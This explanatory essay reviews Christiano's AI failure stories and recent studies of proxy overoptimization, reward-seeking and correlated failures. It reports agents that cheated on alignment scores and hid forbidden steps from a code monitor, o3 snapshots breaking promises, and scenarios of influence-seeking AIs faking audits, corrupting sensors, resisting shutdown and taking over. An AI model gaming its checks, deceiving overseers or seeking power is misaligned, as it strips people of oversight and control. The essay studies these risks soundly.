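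The coefficients in this example are illustrative. Reaching a distance of 5 by best-of-n sampling would take roughly 200 billion answers to each prompt. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000, a distance of about 3.2, and saw true reward rise and then fall within that range. They had chosen the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results at 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterward.

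Larger reward models and more data led to higher true scores and less overoptimization. A larger language model, however, did not exploit the proxy more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that true reward peaked at almost the same distance from each model's starting point. This is weak evidence against the idea that more capable systems automatically exploit a proxy more, though both models were small by current standards.

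Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose a proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so only half of the apparent improvement is real, but the true score still rises. For it to fall, the proxy has to be wrong in some other way, such as being very inaccurate on the unusual answers that heavy optimization finds.

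Some newer training methods learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization still occurs with these methods and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. They used another AI model's judgments to measure quality.

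In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of feedback. The gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons between answers and K is the permitted KL divergence. For small K this is √K, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K exceeds about log M, the feedback contains too little information to justify further optimization. Doubling log M means squaring M, so doubling the useful amount of optimization might require going from 1,000 comparisons to a million.

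Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best true reward they could get at each size. For their smallest proxy model, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1 percent. Plain log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the sharply diminishing returns.

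The mathematical model by Aouad and colleagues also makes the decline look less inevitable. When the proxy gives each answer its expected true score given the data, optimizing it does no harm on average, and the gain levels off. The damage comes from proxies that give high scores to answers about which the data contain little information. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which cautious scoring or combining several reward models reduced overoptimization. They did not test their formula on human preferences, and like Gao and colleagues, they used another model's scores as the true scores.

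### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

The curves describe answers to ordinary prompts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) chose tasks closer to Christiano's examples of persuasion and profit. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to be truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and another language model played 20 different people choosing between them.

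With one method, El and Zou trained the model to write more like the message that most of this simulated audience preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They then compared the trained models with the originals on new items and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the second method. A gain of 5.93 points means that the trained model won 55.93 percent of its contests with the original.

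| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Problem | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 points | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 points | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
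| Social media, Llama | 2.43 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The false statements were often small. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article gave the toll as at least 78. El and Zou also checked one of the gains with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent.

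"Moloch's Bargain" is El and Zou's name for competitive success at the cost of alignment. Not all of their results fit this description. Llama became more popular on social media while producing less disinformation. With the simpler training method, Qwen gained only 0.08 points in sales, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. Some of the dishonesty may therefore come from the training process rather than from what persuades customers. The absolute changes are also small. Llama, for example, produced about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand.

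El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom", but their experiment did not test one, because each model trained separately and no rival adapted in response. The simulated customers also could not return a disappointing product, warn their friends or sue. Such reactions might make honesty more profitable, while competition between several adapting sellers might make deception worse. The experiment supports the narrower claim that training for an audience's approval can make a model less truthful even when its instructions require honesty.

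### Research with and without a score

Alignment research offers a way to compare measurable goals with vague ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this research to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce one of ten failures in a small language model, such as deception, telling users what they want to hear, or obeying disguised harmful requests.

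Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score combined three to five public tests and was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them. Chen and colleagues also kept one test hidden and rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

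The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one. The improvement was smallest for telling users what they want to hear and largest for reward hacking, which is exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants. The top-scoring methods also beat the untrained models on the hidden tests for all ten failures.

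Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for methods to address seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The researchers had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The number of attempts is what matters for Part I. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, and could learn from a new score after each short training run. Anthropic had earlier reported a similar success on a research task with a single numerical score. Its agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap to a model trained on correct labels, for about $18,000.

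This trial and error did not stop the tests from measuring what they were supposed to, partly because Chen and colleagues took precautions. When agents worked on only one test, their gains did not carry over to other tests. Using several different tests made it harder to raise the score without changing the model's behavior because, in terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy left out less of the true goal.

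The agents also sometimes cheated to raise their scores. Monitoring detected this in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might give it a higher score. Others built training data to imitate a test, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. The rate is low, but it includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught, and the agents worked under unusually close supervision. An employer who gives an agent a sales target may check its work much less.

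Choosing which research to do has no comparable score. *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, measures how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had strongly preferred one to the other. They estimate that other experts would agree with that preference 77 percent of the time. The AI models agreed about 41 to 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Only the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did better than chance, and only narrowly. With only 92 pairs, the scores below 50 percent may be due to chance.

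Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the quality of the research. Reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

The contrast between these studies fits Christiano's expectation that AI will advance faster where success is easy to see. But the comparison is not controlled, because Chen and colleagues' agents could try repeatedly, while the models in *TASTE* had to give a judgment without learning from the result. The experts also found the task hard, and before they discussed the proposals, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53 percent of the time. The test measures what experts like, which may differ from what turns out to be useful.

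Developers could train models on such preferences, and this would probably improve the models. But Baig and colleagues call agreement with experts a proxy. A model that learned to satisfy this proxy might write proposals that appeal to safety researchers without leading to better research. Christiano's example of Bob and the election has the same problem.

### From one proxy to a whole society

Gao and colleagues could see where their curves peaked because they had the gold scores, and Chen and colleagues could check the agents' progress on a hidden test. A society has no gold score, so people judge how well it is doing through elections, newspapers, courts and their own experience. In Part I, the systems' targets come to include how things look through these channels. None of the studies includes an optimizer that gradually takes control of the evidence people would use to stop it.

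They also reveal little about what happens when many systems pursue different measures. In the invented city, the police department's system might neglect injuries that the hospital's system counts. Each system could protect something that another leaves out, and the result would depend on which had more influence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove nothing about this case, but their reasoning suggests that the danger would lie in what no system measures. Suppose that nobody measures residents' ability to find out what their government is doing. Any system that could raise its score by weakening that ability would have a reason to do so, and no other system would have a reason to defend it.

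This partly answers Richard Ngo's doubt that millions of systems with simple goals would push in the same direction. The systems could work against one another on everything they measure and still use up the same unmeasured thing. The number of systems would then matter less than what all of their measures omit. But the model describes only one machine, so applying it to many is a large extrapolation. Systems in conflict might block each other's gains. Residents who care about honest government can also vote, protest or move away, while the people in the model do nothing after choosing the proxy.

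## "What failure looks like", Part II: influence-seeking systems and correlated failure

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes systems that pursue a high score only as a means to influence, unlike those in Part I, which keep pursuing a measure after it has stopped tracking what people want. An influence-seeking system behaves well in training because this gains or keeps influence, and it stops behaving well once something else would gain it more. Christiano compares such systems to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, all of which tend to expand unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back.

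The Vox article that Shulman criticized took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Christiano agreed in the comments on *What failure looks like* that this was a mistake and that his wording had probably invited it. He counted control of the military as a central example of influence.

### How training could select for influence

Training tries out a huge number of policies (ways of deciding what to do) and refines the ones that score well. Christiano expects that some policies will eventually understand the world in detail and be able to adapt their behavior to a goal. Some of those may seek influence. They will score well too, because developers modify or discard systems that score badly, and a discarded system has no influence. So developers cannot use the score to tell an influence-seeking system from one that does what they wanted.

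Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target, so influence-seeking policies may be more common. However, training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. But if its grasp of the goal is still imperfect when it reaches that level, a little more influence-seeking could raise the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

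Testing for good behavior may not help, because if a city gives more authority to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best way to gain authority. Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems" and argues that they work only while the suppressor understands more than the system it is checking. Once AI systems can outthink people, people have to automate the checks. If machine learning produces the checkers, they face the same selection for seeming well-behaved. In the invented city from Part I, the program that audits the police system could itself be an influence-seeker.

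John Maxwell, a commenter on the post, doubted that a goal would lead to influence-seeking so readily. Maxwell's example was an AI system that learned to collect power-ups in a boat-racing game without finishing the race. If influence helps with almost any goal, the boat should have finished the race so that its developers would trust it and leave the game running. Maxwell thought that even a boat with a detailed model of its supervisors would go on collecting power-ups. Christiano replied that he worried mostly about influence-seeking arising inside a system because the process that built the system had selected for it, and less about a system being given a goal and then working out that influence would help.

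Jan Kulveit suggested that developers could partly suppress influence-seeking by rewarding systems for using less computation. Influence-seeking may take more computation than simply doing the task, since the system also has to work out what its supervisors expect and when to stop complying. Kulveit did not know whether this approach would keep working as systems grew.

### From useful services to a failure with no recovery

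At first, influence-seeking systems gain influence mainly by being useful and looking harmless. They make money for their owners and give policy advice reasonable enough that people consult them more widely. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated corporation takes the money and disappears, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resisting shutdown after its misconduct is discovered. People broadly understand the danger but cannot say how large it is, and prevention may be expensive. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would have persuaded them to act.

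In a correlated automation failure, many automated systems fail together, so people cannot recover by relying on the rest. Christiano puts the turning point at the moment when society could no longer recover from such a failure. He expects the catastrophe to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. In his scenario, a few systems malfunction in response to a local shock and make it worse. The larger shock exposes other systems to conditions unlike those they were trained in, and they begin to fail too, as do frightened people.

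Christiano describes two causes of failure in this account without separating them much. Some systems fail simply because the conditions are unfamiliar, as any brittle machine might. Others change their behavior because their incentives have changed, leaving them with little to gain from cooperating with institutions that are about to collapse and more to gain from controlling what comes afterward. The onset could look like an ordinary industrial accident or a war, but for Christiano the difference is that the survivors would then share the world with influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to remove.

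The same thing can happen without visible destruction. As armies, police forces and bureaucracies become more automated, a leader's authority depends on a complicated system they do not understand. One day a general issues an order and nothing happens. The government panics and responds strongly, but the response has to go through the same automated institutions. Christiano later conceded that some of the post's language, such as "lots of obvious destruction", understated the outcome, but he still considered the ignored order basically accurate. Vanessa Kosoy imagined an even quieter version, in which AI systems take over mostly by persuasion and kill people only as an afterthought.

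Zack Davis, another commenter, did not understand Part II on first reading but later recognized it as the classic treacherous turn, only "piecemeal across Society in different systems". In Bostrom's version, one machine behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. In Part II, a bank's system, a police department's system and an army's system may each be doing the same, and none needs to be able to defeat humanity alone. Christiano thought failure would come before AI systems could win a war against a united human race, because there are easier ways for people to lose. He worried that stressing these easier ways could mislead people too, by making them think unity and stability were a solution when they would only buy time.

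The selection argument applies even to a single system. Christiano writes that the worry is the same whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents, and whether the trial and error is machine learning or engineers adjusting an automated company. A more distributed world mainly gives influence-seekers more opportunities. Intent alignment would prevent most of the failures in Part II, since a system that tries to do what its operator wants is not waiting for a chance to stop doing so. It would not prevent failures caused by brittleness, because a well-meaning system can still fail in a crisis, and thousands of them could fail together.

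### Whether the systems would act together

Richard Ngo questioned the turning point because the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe. Ngo expected these systems to police one another and strengthen the safeguards, and compared them to the world's political leaders. If every leader launched a coup at once, society might well be unable to recover, but they are unlikely to do so unless they can coordinate and make commitments that still bind them after the catastrophe.

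Wei Dai replied that influence-seeking systems might find a catastrophe a faster or surer route to power than working within the rules. They might cause one because they expect people to organize and take back lost power, because they hope to seize human resources in the confusion, or because they expect people to hand them more power in the hope of ending the crisis. Dai also thought they would not need much coordination. In China's warlord era, many military commanders became warlords at around the same time, which Dai called a correlated "military commander failure". On this view, today's leaders refrain from coups mainly because they cannot see how one would gain them anything they don't already have, especially in rich democracies.

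The Chinese example supports part of Dai's case by showing that people with armed force can defect in the same period without a common plan, once the central authority that restrained them is weak. But the warlords fought one another, and the Chinese people did not permanently lose their country. The failure in Part II also requires the systems to end up collectively beyond human control, which takes more than many simultaneous defections.

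Ngo answered that a catastrophe depended on whether enough systems to cause it, and to benefit from it, could coordinate while other systems opposed them. That seemed difficult to Ngo if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Dai asked whether systems wouldn't eventually reach that point if alignment remained unsolved. If they didn't act, Dai thought, it would probably be only because they expected to gain control of most of the universe anyway, which would be almost as bad. Ngo said that systems probably would reach that point, but was quite uncertain, because it depended on factors such as whether attack is easier than defense, how many powerful systems are mostly aligned, and how willing the others are to gamble. Ngo was mostly unsure whether things would turn out badly in this particular way.

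Ngo later returned to the post looking for examples of influence-seeking systems to quote, and found it "all very vague". It did not explain what the failing systems would be doing or what would make a shock impossible to recover from. Nor did it say whether AI systems would have to control the military or only basic infrastructure, or how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. Ngo therefore lowered the probability of the scenario. The complaint is fair, and it applies to the stage where the number of systems matters most. Christiano gives detailed reasons why one influence-seeking system might survive training, but much less detail about how a large number of them would interact.

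Robin Hanson's objection that Christiano's fear does not fit the literature on agency failures is relevant to this stage too. An employer can dismiss a dishonest manager, hire another and go to court, but those remedies work because most other people are still doing their jobs. A correlated failure would remove them for everyone at once. Experience with one employer and one agent is therefore weak evidence about whether such a failure could happen, though it suggests that isolated failures would be survivable, as Christiano also expected.

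Tobias Baumann similarly noted that companies and other organizations regularly seek influence, and that societies usually keep them in check to some degree. He thought AI might make this old problem better or worse, and that it was hard to predict which.

### What training selects for

In 2019 the selection argument rested on reasoning alone. Researchers can now test a related idea, that training teaches a model to aim for a high score from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, which is the difficulty Christiano described.

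Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies do what their documents say the grader prefers, the model is seeking reward. The researchers put the information in training documents because a model that reads it in a prompt may suspect a test. They included a second authority with the opposite preference because a model that learns only what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too.

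To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version had learned to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

They then examined four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The first experiments used harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the snapshots followed the grader more often as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and the evidence was mixed on the other two.

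In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish its coding task without it. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
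| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke its promise nearly as often before it had seen the documents, so the 87 percent does not mean that the documents taught it to lie. The 9 percent is more telling, because the late snapshot became honest when it believed that honesty would score well, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. A similar pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

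The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study during a training course and did not find the effect. The replication used snapshots of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues found a large difference between two open models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the grader's influence on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

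Even the o3 results do not establish the influence-seeking that Part II describes. Højmark and colleagues point out that their definition of reward-seeking covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim, such as future influence. Only the second kind is influence-seeking in Christiano's sense. The first kind is closer to the systems in Part I, though the researchers warn that such a model might eventually try to take over the process that rewards it.

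### When a trait spreads

Christiano's premise is that influence-seeking policies would *also* score well, and by itself that is not enough to make them spread. The biologist George Price's equation for natural selection makes this clear. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is reproductive success and the bars mark averages. A trait spreads only if it goes along with above-average success.

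Suppose that a model thinks about its grader in 10 percent of its attempts at a task, and that training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its score. If those attempts score 0.8 on average and the others 0.6, the overall average is 0.62, and one round of training raises the share to 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.62, or about 12.9 percent. After ten rounds it reaches about 66 percent. If both kinds of attempt score 0.6, the share stays at 10 percent however long training lasts. Similarly, influence-seeking that scored the same as honest behavior would stay as common as it was at the start. To become dominant, it has to score better or start out more common, so Christiano's guess about how many goals lead to influence-seeking matters a great deal.

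*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies Price's equation to language models to track "hitchhiker" traits, which training amplifies even though the reward does not target them. Unlike behavior that exploits a flaw in the reward, these traits can spread just because they tend to occur in successful answers, much as Christiano feared influence-seeking would. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a related framework that aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on different models and training setups.

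The variety of training tasks may also matter. Training reinforces a trick for sorting lists only on sorting tasks, whereas asking what the grader wants can help on every task. *Physics of RL* explores this with a deliberately simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. The model shows that the argument is coherent, but its numbers are not estimates for real systems.

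Developers can also change what scores well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favor because they lead to behavior that survives training, though it says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers word the training instructions to ask for the behavior the grader rewards. This puts a well-meaning model at less of a disadvantage against one that aims only at the score, which reduces the covariance in Price's equation.

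### Whether similar systems fail together

Christiano's cascade also requires systems to fail at the same time. This could happen if the systems are nearly identical. If two independent checkers each miss 10 percent of errors, only 1 percent get past both. If the second is a copy of the first, it may miss exactly the same errors, so 10 percent would get through.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls this danger "monoculture collapse" and describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would also attract people. But the overlap was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, including models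 from different companies, and organizations are most likely to use those models for important work.

Shared blind spots matter for Christiano's "immune systems" even if no model seeks influence. Developers often use one language model to judge another, and a judge with the same blind spots will approve the mistakes those blind spots cause. Agreement among several systems may then look like a successful check when they have all made the same mistake.

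The study covers wrong answers to test questions, which are very different from a power grid and a bank failing in the same week. Agreement on wrong answers also doesn't show that models would defect together. Still, similarity could weaken Ngo's objection, because copies that reason alike might all decide to defect at the same time without communicating. Similarity would also help developers, since a correction that works on one copy should work on the others, as long as developers find the fault before a crisis exposes it.

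## "Another (outer) alignment failure story": oversight that only ever sees good results

Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* on April 7, 2021, a few months after writing it, when Critch's story of the Production Web reminded him to publish it. The story is mostly about the period when people notice that their proxies are failing and patch them, which Part I of *What failure looks like* covers only briefly. The patches are good and keep working until people can learn about the world only through machines that are rewarded for making it look fine.

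### One factory from boom to breakdown

The story opens with an investment boom. AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, and design the robots that work in them. Other AI systems decide where to invest, relying on forecasts and audits that are also produced by AI. Investors cannot tell whether they are in a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up and don't want to miss out. At this stage people still roughly understand what is happening.

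Christiano uses many examples, but factories appear at most stages. At first, a factory's owner can train a design system by looking at its designs and rewarding the good ones. Before long nobody can judge the designs, because nobody knows what the robots are doing or how a design trades quality against cost. The owner has to judge the system by its results, such as whether customers like the widgets.

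The first serious failure is a fraud in which the factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and the owner receives an excellent fourth-quarter report with no revenue behind it. Similarly, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy also corrupts the communications so that everything still looks fine.

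Christiano writes that these problems are not hard to fix. When somebody later corrects an audit, the owner trains the systems on the corrected figures and adds a large penalty. The systems can predict that people will discover fraud, so they stop committing it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a false report adds 10 points to a system's score and discovery subtracts 100. If the owner penalizes only lies discovered in the same quarter, and the chance of that is 5 percent, the expected penalty is 5 points, so lying raises the system's expected score. If the owner waits a year and the chance rises to 60 percent, the expected penalty is 60 points and honesty is better. A system that could hold the chance at 1 percent forever would gain 9 points on average by lying, however long the owner waited, but no system can do this early in the story.

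People add more layers of checking. They audit the auditors, put cameras in the auditors' offices to catch anyone threatening them, and back up each camera with a hundred others. Meanwhile, the automated factories now mostly make components for other automated factories. Human chief executives decide what to delegate, but they rely on talking points from AI assistants to sound as if they understand the business.

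Regulation follows the same pattern. Untraceable drones could steal, kidnap and extort, so governments introduce surveillance and record-keeping that make somebody liable for any damage. States sign treaties against the worst abuses. People cannot explain how the rules or treaties work, but they can tell that nobody is dying.

For a time, watchdogs can still explain why a danger is real, and their warnings lead to changes. Eventually people cannot tell real warnings from false ones. If they suspect that a factory is making weapons, they can ask an AI auditor, which reports no problem. They can train a more skeptical auditor, but it always reports a problem and can never demonstrate it in terms they understand. When they take the factory apart, they find robots and components whose purpose they cannot work out, even by tracing a part through the supply chain.

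No catastrophe shows up on camera, because the AI systems would forecast and prevent it. Instead, they plant security flaws in the sensors, destroy some of them too quickly for anyone to notice, and seize the data centers that hold the training data. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and replace the data with records that will always show good results, so the factory's reports look better than ever.

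More sensors would not have prevented this, because AI systems can design new ones only to improve a figure people can already measure. To cover a new kind of danger, a person has to anticipate it or pick out the real warning among the false ones, and by the end people do this far too slowly. When asked in the comments how bad the ending was, Christiano thought the systems would most likely either kill humans incidentally while hijacking the sensors, or spend a negligible share of their resources on keeping people alive and happy but powerless.

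### What Christiano assumed

Christiano did not present this story as the future he expected. Compared with what he thought likely, alignment in the story is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. Inner alignment is also a surprisingly small problem. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these.

The failure in the title is "outer" because the story assumes that every system is inner aligned, meaning that it learns what its training rewards, which is making things look good to people who judge them with AI help. Christiano called the assumption of inner alignment one of the least realistic parts of the story. He chose it partly because he cared particularly about outer alignment and partly because it made the story simpler.

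Christiano also described variations on the story. A system might instead optimize for the numbers that enter its own training data, in which case it would need to seize only the computers it runs on. Or it might seek influence, like the systems in Part II, and could then leave the sensors alone as long as people could not take back what it controlled. Christiano thought failure would usually come earlier in these versions. Researchers would have more technical ways to avoid it, but better sensors would help much less.

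Christiano guessed that 3 to 30 years would pass between a "kind of weird" world and a singularity, when change becomes too fast for people to follow. His story is set near the 3-year end. A much faster transition would be far scarier, and a much slower one would be less scary, mainly because people would have time to solve the problem. One reader asked why he expected a better outcome than the story's, since the story already assumes a competent society and easy inner alignment. He answered that he expected people to have more time and make much more progress.

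The story may also overestimate society. Christiano doubted that people would be so competent and united, and thought there was a likely family of stories in which AI systems commit fraud and theft everywhere and civilization falls apart much earlier. He left those for another time. Assuming a competent society makes the story a useful test of oversight, because inattentive regulators don't cause the ending.

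### What changes when there are many systems

Rivalry between countries prevents people from stopping. Partway through the story, they still understand enough to shut everything down, or to leave the new factories idle while experts work out what they do. But a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China did not. For the same reason, people strongly prefer safeguards that do not make them less competitive.

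Oversight also changes when AI systems do most of it. A human auditor who took a bribe would leave traces that other people could find. In the story's later stages, machines build the sensors, maintain the communications and judge what the sensors record, so an honest check would need at least one part of this chain to be independent of the rest. The chain can fail even if it is all part of one very large system, and Christiano later studied sensor corruption as a problem with a single AI. The use of many systems mainly explains how people came to rely on the chain one piece at a time.

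The drone regulations make someone liable for every recorded harm, which feeds the harm back into the reward of every AI system in the world. This policy is sensible, but it gives otherwise unrelated systems a shared incentive to ensure that nobody records any harm. It also answers Ngo's doubt that the systems in Part I would push in the same direction, because in the 2021 story people give them a reason to do so.

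A reader asked why the AI systems seemed to be on the same team. Christiano replied that they constantly fight one another, mostly in ordinary ways, as when the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King compete for customers. But he thought that if many of them would do better in a world where people are deluded, they would tend to bring about that world. He had no strong view on whether they would need to coordinate explicitly.

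### Why nobody sounds the alarm

A common interest is not enough to keep every system quiet. Another reader asked why an inspecting AI could not earn a huge reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano agreed that if people could follow such an exposé, they could train some AI systems to explain the risks, without needing conflict between systems. The plan therefore has to be one that people would not see as clearly bad even after someone pointed out every catch. It might involve tiny machines with complicated behavior, or computer systems interacting in ways that people could not work out or feasibly simulate.

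This is a strong assumption, and Christiano called it one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his usual view. He expected events to become incomprehensible eventually, but thought AI systems would more likely have had time to solve alignment first. Another reader compared the inspector's problem to that of someone reporting a flaw in a very complicated financial product, and thought the story would read about the same with "complex financial product" in place of "AI". The reader recalled that in the run-up to the 2008 crisis, even the specialists admitted they did not fully understand what they were selling.

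Wei Dai asked why safety researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment. They might, for example, have AI advisers propose training methods and criticize one another's proposals, or use debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. Christiano replied that they do. The systems in the story are products of such methods, or of better ones that people had thought of by then, and it wasn't clear that any of them changed the outcome. Dai wanted the story to explain what went wrong when researchers tried, but the story simply assumes that AI-assisted alignment fails.

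Dai again raised the danger of propaganda, which he expected to wreck society before the sensors failed. Christiano thought people would have AI systems screen their messages, and that a defender as capable as the attacker could recognize messages likely to mislead. Senders could also put down a deposit they would lose if they did harm. Dai then gave a harder case, in which an AI imitates an ordinary conversation about philosophy to win someone over to a chosen conclusion. A filter that blocked this might also block honest changes of mind, and people's moral views would then depend on what the filters let through. Christiano hoped people would put off such questions until the dangerous period was over. He compared the whole problem to cybersecurity, and thought it might be too hard for civilization to cope with, though not especially hard in principle.

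### Whose failure it is

Critch asked whether "outer alignment failure" described the whole ecosystem of machines or each machine in it. Christiano answered that "every single machine in the story is misaligned", and denied that the story was about helpful machines whose interactions had bad results. Each machine searches for plans that people will judge good in hindsight. Together they bring about a world that looks good in hindsight, so all of them succeed at what they are trying to do.

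Christiano's evidence was that the systems do things they could easily tell their operators would not want. The systems running the factory that fakes its earnings can predict that the owner will be unhappy to find out months later. The watchdogs frighten or comfort people on request, and none explains honestly what is going on. An aligned watchdog would explain to people how the sensors might fail and recommend policies to prevent it. The machines that build the sensors deliberately build in the flaws. He accepted that running a factory or an investment fund takes many AI systems, but he thought it still made sense to work on their motives because particular systems try to bring about each bad result.

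Changing those motives would prevent the ending. Rivalry would still stop any one country from shutting down its factories, but with honest auditors a country would have much less reason to shut them down. So in this story, most of the harm would disappear if each system did what its operator wanted.

Alignment may not be the only remedy. Rohin Shah, summarizing the story for a newsletter, thought that greatly reducing either the alignment failure or the coordination failure would make the story implausible. Christiano's own list of solutions included deals made in advance and a strong, competent world government. When a reader suggested using AI negotiators to broker an international halt, Christiano said this might be the easiest way to avoid the failure, though it was not his focus. He also denied that intent alignment would remove every existential risk from AI.

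### Employees, performance reviews and revolts

Christiano retold the story in December 2021, when Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. This time he compared AI systems to employees who care only about their performance reviews. Such employees can do a lot of useful work, and a manager who catches one faking a week's results can start judging results over a month. A longer review period is a good fix for every failure people have seen. Any remaining danger is then slower to unfold or more elaborate than anything they have experienced, so those who argue for stopping have little evidence to offer.

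He described an AI that manages warehouse logistics from a data center. The data center receives records of how well deliveries went, which may become training data months later. Suppose the system falsifies the records once, and people catch it and add the incident to the training data as an example of bad behavior. The system might learn to concentrate on deliveries, but the data would also fit the lesson that if it ever falsifies the records again, it must stop people from adding the correction.

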